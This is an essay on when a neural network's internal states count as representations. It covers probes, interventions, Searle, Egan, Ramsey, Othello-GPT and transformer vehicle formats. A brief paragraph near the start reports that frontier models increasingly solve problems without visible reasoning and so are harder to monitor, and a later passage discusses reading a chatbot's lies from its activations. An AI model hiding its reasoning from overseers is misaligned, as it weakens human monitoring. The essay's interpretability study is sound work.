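# When a neural network's internal states count as representations, and how to tell what they represent

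## What it means for an internal state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris, a fear of spiders and a sentence about the weather all have it. At least since Franz Brentano in the 1870s, philosophers have asked how a physical thing such as a brain could have states of this kind. The same question now comes up for artificial neural networks. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of these networks, often report that a pattern of activity "represents" a position on a game board, the truth of a statement or a plan. Taken literally, this means that a physical state inside a computer is about something and can be right or wrong about it.

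The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the text they write is a poorer guide to how they reach their answers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written steps, mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only reached problems that take about six minutes.

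### Networks, probes and interventions

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. In the plainest kind of network, one layer computes

h′ = f(Wh + b)

where h is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b a list of constants and f the non-linear function. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector. It may have thousands of entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, along which some property of the input may vary. Language models are more elaborate. They cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), compute an activation vector for each token at each layer, and end with a probability for every token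 that might come next.

Engineers choose a neural network's layout and a loss, which is a number that measures how bad an output is, but they don't set the weights by hand. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. A training program runs the network on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The trained network can do its task, but its weights have no labels. If an activation vector encodes whether a word is a noun, someone has to discover that, because no engineer put it there.

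One tool for this is the probe, a small separate model that researchers train to read a property from activation vectors. Suppose they have vectors for several thousand words and know which of the words are nouns. The simplest probe learns a direction w and a threshold, computes the product w·h for each vector h, and classifies the word as a noun when the result exceeds the threshold. If it does well on new words, the vectors carry easily readable information about whether a word is a noun. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that such a result cannot show whether the system itself uses that information.

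For that, researchers use interventions, in which they change an internal state directly and observe what the network does. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding provides a notation for this in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. An upstream part of the network turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and a downstream part turns h(s) into the output. An intervention replaces h(s) with another vector and lets the downstream part run as usual. The new vector may lack some component of the old one (ablation), contain activations from a different input (patching), or lie further along a chosen direction (steering).

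### Vehicle and content

On a paper map, a thin line of blue ink can stand for a wide river. Philosophers call the line the vehicle, meaning the physical or computational item that does the representing, and they call what it represents the content. In a neural network, the vehicle might be the activation of a single unit, a direction in activation space or a whole pattern of activity. The content might be that a word is a noun, or that a picture shows a dog.

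Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and for its content, the thing represented. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers. In one, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that weights connect features to one another, which places features inside the network. They also wrote of dog-related features "including heads", but a dog's head is in the world, or in the photograph. Vehicles and content raise questions that need different research. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask, as a question about content, whether language models represent causal facts about real things or only the grammar and distribution of words. Whether vehicles line up with individual neurons or with directions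 that cut across many neurons is a separate question, and a researcher could answer it correctly while being wrong about what any of them represents.

### Conditions of satisfaction and direction of fit

A vehicle has content when it is about something. The standard vocabulary for this comes from John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983), which opens by defining intentionality as the property by which many mental states "are directed at or about or of objects and states of affairs" (quoted in Baumgartner and Klawitter). The term does not mean acting on purpose. An intention to ring the dentist is about something, but so is the belief that the dentist is closed, which nobody forms on purpose. Everything that is intentional in the sense that applies to actions is also intentional in Searle's sense, but not the reverse (Kissine 2007).

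Searle writes an intentional state as S(p), where p is the content and S is the psychological mode, such as believing or wanting. According to a review of *Intentionality*, the content determines the state's conditions of satisfaction, or how the world must be for the state to be correct or fulfilled. The mode determines its direction of fit, or whether the state is supposed to match the world or the world to match the state.

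A farmer may believe that it is raining in Leeds, or want it to be. The two states have the same content and the same condition of satisfaction, which is rain in Leeds, so on a dry day neither is satisfied. The belief is then false, and the farmer ought to give it up. There is nothing wrong with the desire, but the weather would have to change to fulfil it. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit, which is mind-to-world for the belief and world-to-mind for the desire. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on Searle, offers a rough test, which is whether it makes sense to call the state true or false.

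A map, like a belief, is supposed to match the world, so if it shows a bridge that doesn't exist, the map is wrong. But maps are a harder case than beliefs, in ways that matter for networks. Their accuracy is often a matter of degree, since a coastline can be slightly or badly wrong. The philosopher Anne Jaap Jacobson, in *Anxiety about the internal*, doubts that similarity can yield conditions that are simply met or unmet, and observes that a colour sample can match a study wall without being about it. A commenter on the essay replied that similarity does yield conditions of accuracy, given a definite target and a measure of closeness to it. A toddler's blocky aeroplane is a less accurate model of a given aircraft than a hobbyist's, though there is no point between them where the model goes from false to true. That seems right, so "correct or incorrect" has to include "more or less accurate".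 But something must still determine what the target is.

For a map, people fix it. Searle calls the intentionality of words derived, meaning that they borrow it from the original intentionality of the minds that use them, and the same plausibly holds of a map. An activation vector might be in the same position, with a content only because a researcher has attached a label to it. (Searle denied that computer programs have any intentionality of their own, an objection that bears on what the word "representation" should claim.)

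### Why content brings the possibility of error

Conditions of satisfaction are conditions on the world, and a state that has them can, at least in principle, be present when the world does not meet them. This is misrepresentation. The farmer, for example, can have the belief about Leeds whether or not it rains there. Smoke, by contrast, carries information about fire but does not misrepresent anything when it comes from a theatre's smoke machine. If someone in the audience infers a fire, that person has made the mistake.

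A state's content cannot simply be whatever the state occurs with, because then the state could never be wrong. Suppose a state occurs in response to dogs and also, in poor light, to horses. One could call it a dog representation that is sometimes wrong, or a representation of dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light that is always right. Jerry Fodor called this choice the disjunction problem, and a list of correlations will not solve it.

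*Representation in large language models* (2025) does not require that a state be able to misrepresent in order to count as a representation, and notes that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success at a particular task. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that signals a nearby predator. It may serve the animal better if it errs towards false alarms, because fleeing needlessly does much less harm than missing an attack. A representation can therefore be useful even when it is often inaccurate. But its content still allows for error, since it can be mostly inaccurate only if it has accuracy conditions that it mostly fails to meet.

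### The thin and thick senses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" usually has a much thinner meaning. Harding notes that practitioners often use it as a synonym for "intermediate activation", so every internal state of a network counts as a representation. Baker and colleagues describe the broadest version of this thin sense, in which any non-constant function of some data is a representation of that data. Under that version, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The thin sense is good enough for many purposes. For example, it lets researchers study how much task-relevant information a layer keeps and discards without first settling a philosophical dispute.

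Information alone cannot account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first this person reaches left for things that are on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the activity in their visual system depends on the scene as reliably as it does in anyone else, so it carries just as much information.

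The thick sense is the philosophical one, and it is stricter. An internal state must stand for something, be capable of being right or wrong about it, and affect how the system works because it stands for that thing. Williams and colleagues suspect that machine learning researchers use the word "representation" because they assume that activations play some such role. If so, researchers can easily find a representation in the thin sense and report it as one in the thick sense.

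In 2024, Huh and colleagues put forward the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared networks by checking whether inputs that lie close together in one network's activation space also lie close together in another's. The match improved as models got larger and better, and they proposed that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept calling activations "representations" for engineering purposes. They object that the hypothesis moves from this use to a claim about what the activations are about, which a match between two sets of activations does not determine.

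Harding's toy case makes it hard to accept that engineers can keep the thin sense and leave the thick one to philosophers. Suppose that engineers have trained BERT, a language model from 2018, further to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, and that it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that this happens because the model takes the noun "waltzes" for a verb.

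This is an ordinary thing to say about a model's mistake, but Harding stresses that it may be false. For it to be true, some state in the network would have to be about the part of speech of "waltzes". That state would have to be the one appropriate to a verb, and later layers would have to process the sentence accordingly. In the thin sense, the activation vector for "waltzes" is just a function of the sentence, so it can't be mistaken about anything.

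The wrong output is also not enough to show that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. BERT might have correctly represented it as a noun and rejected the sentence for some other reason, perhaps because "danced" rarely takes an object. The two explanations call for different repairs. Under the first, changing the part-of-speech state from verb to noun should tend to improve the verdict, while under the second there is no verb state to correct. Harding allows that networks may turn out to have no representations of linguistic properties, which would make every explanation of this type false, but reaching that conclusion also requires knowing what such a representation would be.

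### The order of work

Anyone making or judging a claim that a network represents something does best to start by deciding how strong the claim is meant to be. The next step is to identify the vehicle, which is the unit, direction or pattern that is supposed to carry the content. One can then test whether the vehicle carries the information, whether the network uses it, and whether it can be wrong. One can also ask whether the network as a whole works like an algorithm over the represented variables, or whether a map-like structure inside it guides what it does. The results still have to fit an account of what would make the state correct, and the disjunction problem returns at this step. After that, one can ask whether the network registers its own errors and whether the state works more like a belief or more like a goal. Stating the content in a sentence that another person can check comes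 last because the wording depends on all the earlier steps.

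## Deciding what the word "representation" should claim

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to give legal moves a high probability. Li and colleagues then trained probes on its activation vectors to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, and the probes had an error rate of only 1.7%.

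People who agree on every measurement in the Othello-GPT experiment may still disagree about whether the model represents the board, because they disagree about what kind of claim that is.

### Four views of content

A realist holds that content is a real property of an internal state, one it would have even if no researcher ever looked, and that this content helps explain what the system does. So a realist about the Othello board has to say what gives the state its content and what that content explains. The second question is hard for a neural network because anyone can compute the output from the activation vector and the weights of the later layers without mentioning content. One response is to treat content as a cause in its own right. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* proposes that neural signals get their causal power from what they mean to the organism.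 A more modest realist can say that content explains why the network tends to succeed when the state matches the board and fail when it doesn't, a pattern over many runs that the arithmetic for a single run does not show.

Daniel Dennett's interpretationism attributes beliefs and desires to a system on the basis of its behaviour. To predict a chess computer's next move, it usually helps to treat the computer as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are, and then to work out what it ought to do. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. On this view, if the stance reliably yields good predictions, the computer has those beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its insides makes the attribution true. Aizawa's *Evidence for Representation* describes the idea as treating talk of representation as a summary of real patterns in behaviour, rather than as naming something that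 might explain the behaviour. An interpretationist can find the Othello probes interesting but doesn't need them, because the test is whether the model's moves, over many games, make sense as those of a player who knows the position. The drawback is that "it thought D3 was black" no longer refers to a faulty internal state that someone could find and repair.

Frances Egan takes internal mechanisms more seriously than this, but not their content. Egan, in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, begins with a device that adds. Suppose that an interpretation I assigns a number to each of the device's physical states. The device adds if, whenever it is in states a and b, they cause a state c such that

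I(c) = I(a) + I(b)

The mapping shows how the causes inside the device are organised. One can say that a, b and c represent numbers, but Egan sees little point in asking whether they really do. Egan treats early vision the same way. A mechanism there takes light intensities across an image as input and outputs the rate at which the intensity changes. To explain how this helps an animal to see, Egan adds an "ecological component", meaning facts about the animal's normal surroundings, including which things in them reliably correlate with which internal states. The calculation and these facts together explain the animal's success. "This cell represents an edge" is a gloss on that explanation, an informal description that serves the theorist's purposes.

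One purpose is to separate the mechanism's accurate runs from its mistakes. In Egan's account, a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, its internal state correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. A theorist may choose the gloss "fly" to explain the frog's role in its niche, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. This makes the disjunction problem less serious, but it also means that whether a frog makes a mistake by snapping at a pellet depends on what someone is trying to explain.

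Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that one cannot be a realist about vehicles and a deflationist about content, because scientists use content to find vehicles. Experimenters look for neural signals that correlate with some variable, provisionally take the signals to represent it, and then revise the vehicle and the content together. Probing fits this description well, since nobody can train a probe for nouns without first deciding to look for nouns. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees about the practice but answers that the experimental variable is one of the objective facts that help determine content, not the content itself, and that a provisional label may guide a discovery without belonging to the finished theory. That reply seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open, as Egan says, whether such facts determine content by themselves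 or only together with the theorist's interests. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* takes the realist side. Egan suggests that "face" is merely a handy label for activity in the fusiform gyrus, a brain region, but the paper argues that some parts of cognitive science use content within the theory itself.

Eliminativists would drop the notion of content. *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* points out that their view is close to pragmatism, which agrees that mental content is not real but finds it useful to posit. Radical enactivism is milder. According to *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, it holds that cognition does not always rest on manipulating contentful representations. An eliminativist about neural networks could keep every probe and every intervention, but would have to give up any explanation that depends on a state being wrong, such as Harding's suggestion that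 BERT rejected a sentence because it took "waltzes" for a verb.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey asked in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) what a state does in a system as a representation that it would not do as a mere cause, a question known as the job description challenge. A rifle's firing pin, for example, is a mere cause. It moves forward when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge. Nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger, even though an observer could accurately infer the trigger's position from the pin, and holding the pin back would stop the shot. Calling the pin a representation would explain nothing about the rifle.

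Ramsey thought that much of cognitive science had the same problem. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of the book, Tonneau (2011) says that Ramsey accepts the structured representations of the classical computational theory of mind, but thinks many other things that scientists call representations are closer to receptors, transducers or causal mediators. A cell that fires when an edge is in view and excites the next cell is a receptor. On the face of it, a unit in an image classifier is also a receptor if it becomes active for pictures of dogs and raises the probability of the label "dog".

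The challenge applies directly to arguments in interpretability, because the firing pin would also pass probing and intervention tests. Passing these tests is good evidence only of something weaker than representation in the thick sense, unless the intervention also shows that later layers use the state in a way that makes sense only given its content.

Motor commands also raise this problem, because they do not describe anything and may look like plain triggers. Ward (2026), in *Directive Representation and the Job Description Challenge*, answers that such a state is a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome in a way that does not depend on any particular behaviour. If a state in a robot always produces the same arm movement, it is a trigger. A state that gets the hand to the cup by whatever movement the obstacles allow has a claim to represent reaching the cup. Ward concludes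 that scientists should attribute content to states of this kind much more sparingly.

### Krakauer and Ramsey on causal mediators

In 2026 the neuroscientist John Krakauer joined Ramsey in raising this objection to recent attempts to test for neural representations, including one by Pohl and colleagues (2024). Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises Krakauer and Ramsey's argument that advocates of these tests overstate what they gain by positing representations, because treating the same states as causal mediators explains and predicts equally well. They want a higher standard of evidence, based, for example, on how higher-level computations "consume" the state.

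Other work offers some answers, though none of it is a point-by-point reply. Aizawa thinks that the search for correlations misses a second source of evidence, inference from behaviour to an unobserved cause. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps, because this would explain how they find their way through mazes. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells in the hippocampus that they took to represent a rat's position and orientation 23 years later, in 1971. Aizawa compares this reasoning to that of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whose work on nerve cells won a Nobel Prize. The comparison shows that positing hidden states is respectable science, but not that the hidden states have content, since a causal mediator can be hidden too. Tolman's case is stronger only because a map, unlike a mere mediator, would explain why the rats' routes suit the layout of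 the maze.

According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan question the assumption that representation starts with single neurons encoding information. They think representation lies in "latent structures" that govern the behaviour of the whole organism, so finding that one cell is only a relay would matter little. Representation could also lie in such structures in an artificial network, even if no single unit does anything recognisable.

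Another answer is that the word is useful to scientists. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), responding to Ramsey's earlier criticism, argues that neuroscientists who speak of a neuron as representing a face can refer directly to the face and leave out the light, the retina and everything else in between. Without that way of speaking, they would lack a convenient justification for singling out the distant cause. This is a real advantage for the scientist, but Egan could accept it without believing that the neuron has any content of its own.

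### What is lost if "represents" becomes "mediates"

Othello-GPT can be used to check what "representation" adds to "mediator". The probes read part of the activation vector, which we can call b. The mediator claim is that the list of moves causes b, and b affects the probabilities of the next move. Anyone who knows this can predict that changing b will change the output, and can learn from enough experiments which change in b produces which change in the output, without saying that b is about anything.

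But different orders of moves can lead to the same Othello position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. If b represents the position, b should be much the same after every sequence that leads to it, including sequences that never occurred in training. The weaker claim that b mediates between moves and output does not predict this, because it would be just as true if b were a transcript of the game. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* that questions about representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction, and this example shows that connection.

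Someone who prefers to call b a mediator can reply that b varies with the position and does not depend on the order of moves. This restores the prediction, but it describes b in terms of the board, which is not part of the causal chain because the network receives only tokens. The revised mediator account therefore already includes most of what a representational account would say, except that b can be wrong.

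Suppose that after a long game, b has the value that normally goes with a black piece on D3, when the piece there is white, and the network proposes an illegal move. In causal terms there is no error, since b had a certain value and the output followed. The word "represents" lets us say that the network wrongly represented D3 as black and chose a move that would have been legal if it were. A researcher can check this by testing whether the move is legal on the board that the probes read out. If it is, the fault lies in the layers that compute b, and if not, it lies in later layers.

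A mediator theorist could find the same fault by comparing b with its usual value for that position. Egan would add that the purpose of a gloss is to sort runs into correct and mistaken ones. Both points are fair, and they narrow the disagreement considerably. The realist must still defend the claim that the standard of correctness belongs to the network and would apply to b even if nobody had labelled the squares. A researcher who has a probe and an intervention but no evidence for that claim can write "mediates" instead of "represents" without leaving out anything they have shown.

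### Derived content and the Chinese room

John Searle thought that no computer program could meet that standard. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to choose which characters to send out when others come in, recognizing them only by shape. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. But Searle knows no Chinese, so he understands neither the questions nor the answers.

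A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form. In the room, Searle follows such rules perfectly but doesn't understand the characters. He concludes that following the rules is not enough for understanding, whether a person or a machine follows them. The characters have meaning only for the people outside. Searle says their intentionality is derived, like that of ink on a map, as is the intentionality of every symbol in a computer.

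The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand a word. Others proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Whether these answers work is still disputed. A defender of the first reply can say that the man who has memorised the rules contains a second system, whose understanding he cannot access.

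The person who wrote the rule book in Searle's room could have told him what the characters meant. Language models have no such author, since their weights are learned in training, and nobody decided that b in Othello-GPT should correspond to the board. If b has content only because people gave it some, they did so after the network was already using b to pick moves.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states of language models have what Sprevak and Fallon call intrinsic content, meaning content that does not depend on interpreters. Roughly, a state has such content if it carries information about something in the world and training kept it because that information helped the system succeed. They add that having such content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. They could therefore accept that nothing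 in the Chinese room understands Chinese and still deny that all the room's contents come from interpreters. Searle would deny that a state can be about something in a system that understands nothing, because he tied original intentionality to the causal powers of brains.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, maintains that the problem remains unsolved, and two readers raise objections in comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière's own summary of their paper. One argues that meaning still enters from outside, through the people who write the training texts, set the targets and interpret the results. This commenter adds that a thermometer correlates with temperature, and that extra causal complexity makes no difference in principle. The other, Wojciech Kryszak, notes that engineers also tune the internal states of common industrial feedback controllers to guide successful behaviour,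 and asks why tuning by gradient descent should confer content if tuning by hand does not. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller has a very simple content, but then a great many systems would have content. Or they could require more than information and selection, but then their account is incomplete.

### The meaning of outputs and the content of internal states

Searle's Chinese room conflates the question of whether the slips of paper mean anything with the question of whether anything inside the room does. Claims about chatbots have the same ambiguity. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them.

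Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was still false, which would mean that her intention, not the natural interpretation, determined what "bat" meant. If a language model prints the same sentence without any such intention, nothing determines what "bat" means. They accept that readers can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such text.

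Even if a language model's sentences mean nothing because the model has no communicative intentions, its internal states could still have content. There might be a direction in activation space along which the word "bat" has one value in texts about caves and another in texts about cricket, and that value might affect which words the model outputs. Whether the direction represents the difference between the animal and the equipment depends on what information it carries, how later layers use it and what its function is. The argument from a speaker's intentions doesn't settle this, because it is about utterances and an activation vector is not an utterance. Meaningful text doesn't establish that there are internal representations either, since every sentence in a printed phrasebook means something and a phrasebook has no internal processing.

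So neither fluent text nor a good argument that the text is meaningless is good evidence about whether a model's internal states have content. But if researchers found internal states that worked as intentions to communicate, that would cast serious doubt on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise. A direction that only distinguishes two kinds of bat is far from being such an intention.

### How far the verdicts differ

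Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet five conditions from well-known theories of mental representation. The conditions are that a model's internal states carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, take part in reasoning that follows familiar patterns, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on the Othello probes, experiments in which changing activations changed the outputs, studies of how models arrange colours and directions, and the training process itself. They find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but the data are inconclusive on whether the models also have beliefs and desires, which would require stable dispositions to act.

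This is a useful survey, but a state can meet a condition that a theory imposes without meeting the theory's full demands. The firing pin carries information and affects behaviour. The information condition itself comes in several strengths. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state r carries the information that p only if, given suitable background conditions,

P(p | r) = 1

whereas looser accounts ask only that r make p more probable than it was. With an error rate of 1.7%, the Othello probes give good evidence of the looser relation and do not establish Dretske's. The case for representation in language models rests on several conditions holding of the same state, and a result about colours in one model does not add to a result about Othello squares in another.

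Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, uses a stricter standard and is more sceptical. Wu grants that networks contain statistical encodings, which compress regularities in their training data, and doesn't object to calling these representations for some purposes. But Wu is concerned with representation in roughly the thick sense, with the further requirement that a state's failures count as failures within the system's own organisation and not just to an observer. Wu thinks that language models perform very well without clearly having acquired states of this kind. A state that qualifies as a representation for Goldstein and Levinstein could easily fail the further requirement.

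Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, in a paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise, conclude that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the concepts in cognitive science and scientific modelling. The differences concern semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. This conclusion need not contradict Goldstein and Levinstein, because Poth and Schuster are describing what AI researchers mean by the word, while Goldstein and Levinstein are describing what networks contain. A network could have representations in the philosopher's sense even if its builders never used the word that way.

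Baker and colleagues say that even their own group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists may not share one concept of representation. Rather than choose one, they ask whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could use, and whether they do use it. A state can meet some of these conditions and not others. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, and the animal needs that information, but a simple linear readout could recover it only after much more processing. A rat in a maze may have an easily readable record of the texture of the walls that does not help it find food. Baker and colleagues use these conditions to define three levels, on which representations are states that carry information, states that the system could use,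 or states that it does use. They stress that the stricter levels are not automatically more correct.

A successful linear probe for the Othello board supports the claim that the network could use the information, but not that it does. The levels also don't settle what a state represents. Baker and colleagues note that if carrying information is enough, a cell in the visual cortex simultaneously represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture. Considering how the information is actually used narrows the options, though the frog example suggests that it may still leave more than one.

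### Whether interpretability needs philosophy

Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers already rely on answers to questions like these, usually without stating them. For example, some methods break a network's activity down into simpler "features", and the same method may find a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers often treat this as a defect, which makes sense only if one assumes that there is one true way to divide up the network. Philosophers of biology gave up that assumption for living things, which biologists can study as organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. Similarly, researchers who want to detect deception inside a model first need some idea of what lying is and whether the model has the states that lying requires.

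Millière and Buckner (2026) argue similarly in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that, in the wider debate, background assumptions about meaning and representation determine which evidence people count as relevant, so well-informed researchers can study the same system and reach opposite conclusions. Their example of a bad argument is the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. This confuses the training objective with a full description of what the system does. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online forum discussion, complains more specifically that most interpretability work does not address misrepresentation at all.

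An engineer may reply that the field has managed without settling what "representation" means. If shifting activations along some direction makes a model more polite, the method works regardless of what the direction represents. Neuroscientists found place cells without first agreeing on a theory of content. This attitude has philosophical support too. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa, also in Sprevak and Fallon's summary, argue that the vagueness of "representation" in neuroscience is an advantage because it lets researchers choose their commitments as their theories develop. They think settling on one definition now would be premature.

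The engineer has a good case when it comes to steering and prediction, because the results can be checked against the model's behaviour. The case is weaker when the internal state is meant to correct the behaviour. Suppose a company wants to know whether a chatbot's statement is a lie, and reads the answer from a direction in the chatbot's activations that separates true sentences from false ones in a test set. The direction might track what the model takes to be true, what most people would say, or what the training data repeated most often. All three could give the same readings on the test set, and designing an experiment to separate them requires first deciding what it means for the model to take something to be true.

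## Choosing which part of the network carries the content

A language model could carry content in single neurons, regions of activation space, distances between vectors, attention patterns, weights, or directions, such as one that separates true sentences from false ones. The choice of which part to study matters because every later test depends on it. A researcher who chooses the wrong part may miss something the network does represent, or may find a pattern that comes more from the search method than from the network.

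### Neurons, directions and regions

A single neuron is the easiest part of a network to study, because a researcher can record, silence or stimulate it. Early work on image classifiers found units that seemed to encode attributes such as red or a vertical edge, which encouraged researchers to look for content in single neurons. But Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One could say that the second neuron represents "cat's face or car front", but if the network labels cats and cars differently, its later layers must be using other neurons to tell them apart. In that case, some combination of neurons carries the content "cat".

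Directions are the usual alternative to single neurons. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that networks encode information as a sum of feature vectors, each of which may involve many neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the best-known example, a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which counts against the labels "bridge" and "famous landmark". When the researchers held the direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction can affect the output,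 but it is weaker evidence about what the direction does at ordinary values.

A plain sum of directions doesn't record which features belong to the same object. A red square beside a blue circle and a blue square beside a red circle would both give red + blue + square + circle. A network that treats the two scenes differently must use more than these four directions. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that researchers don't yet understand how, or whether, networks combine feature vectors to represent such relations. If two inputs have the same readings along the chosen directions but the network responds to them differently, the choice of directions is wrong.

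Some contents may not lie along a line. If a network arranged the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday, the vehicle for "Tuesday" would be a region of that circle. Neuroscientists similarly describe the activity of large groups of neurons as a position on a low-dimensional surface called a manifold. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* argues that such positions are genuine vehicles, because experimenters can change the output by changing them and because the same manifolds recur across animals. If a researcher mistakes a region for a direction, pushing activations further in that direction will tend to degrade the output soon, instead of strengthening the effect.

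### Distances, attention patterns and weights

Today's language models are mostly transformers. Each layer adds something to every token's activation vector, and the running totals make up the residual stream. Parts of each layer called attention heads move information between tokens. For a token i, a head computes a query vector q, and for each token j that i can draw on, a key vector k. It then computes

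score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. The head converts the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1, and copies in information from the other tokens in those proportions. The table of these weights is the attention pattern.

In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues that in networks with attention heads, the distance between two vectors can also carry content. A relation between vectors can represent a relation between things only if some operation in the network uses it, and attention heads do this when they compare vectors. An older recurrent network compresses the text into a single hidden vector and has no step that compares embeddings (the vectors for tokens), so Mallory doesn't count distances between its embeddings as representations. But the score above is a product that also depends on the lengths of the vectors, so a researcher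 who plots ordinary distances may be measuring a relation that no head computes.

An attention pattern is easy to inspect, but it shows only where a head copies from. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", a head that gives "dog" most of the weight for "it" seems to carry the information that "it" refers to the dog. A researcher can test this by keeping the pattern fixed and replacing the vector copied from "dog". If the model then treats "it" as referring to a cat, the copied vector carried the content.

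One advantage of weights is that researchers can study them without choosing test inputs. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework for interpreting a transformer's parameters without running the model. But weights stay the same from one input to the next, so Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, infers that if they represent anything, it is something general that the model learned from its training text. The weights could represent that Paris is in France, but not that D3 is black in the current game of Othello.

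Mallory concludes that there is no single right answer. A network may have several kinds of vehicle at once, and several formats, or ways of organising vehicles. In some methods of numbering tokens, the numbers work like arbitrary names, so it means nothing for two tokens to have neighbouring numbers. Other vehicles are analogue, so that similar values stand for similar things, as the height of the liquid does in a thermometer. Mallory counts variation in a vehicle as part of the format only if later operations respond to it.

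### Klein's case for simple formats

Klein applies much the same test and gets a plainer picture. In Klein's account, what defines a format is the operations one can perform on it and what stays the same when one performs them. Items in a list have an order, so one can sort them, whereas items in a set do not. A tree or a graph has more structure than a list. In a transformer where every token can draw on every other, reordering the input vectors merely reorders the output vectors in the same way:

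T(PX) = P T(X)

Here X is the table of input vectors, with one row per token, T is the transformer, and P is the reordering. The basic operations therefore treat the residual stream as an unordered collection of vectors, and word order matters only because engineers add a code for each token's position.

Most models that generate text also have a mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask gives the vectors an order, but it prevents later words from changing the vectors of earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, yet a masked transformer computes the same vector for it in both. Klein concludes that the format is at most linear, like a list, while humans seem to need something richer to process language.

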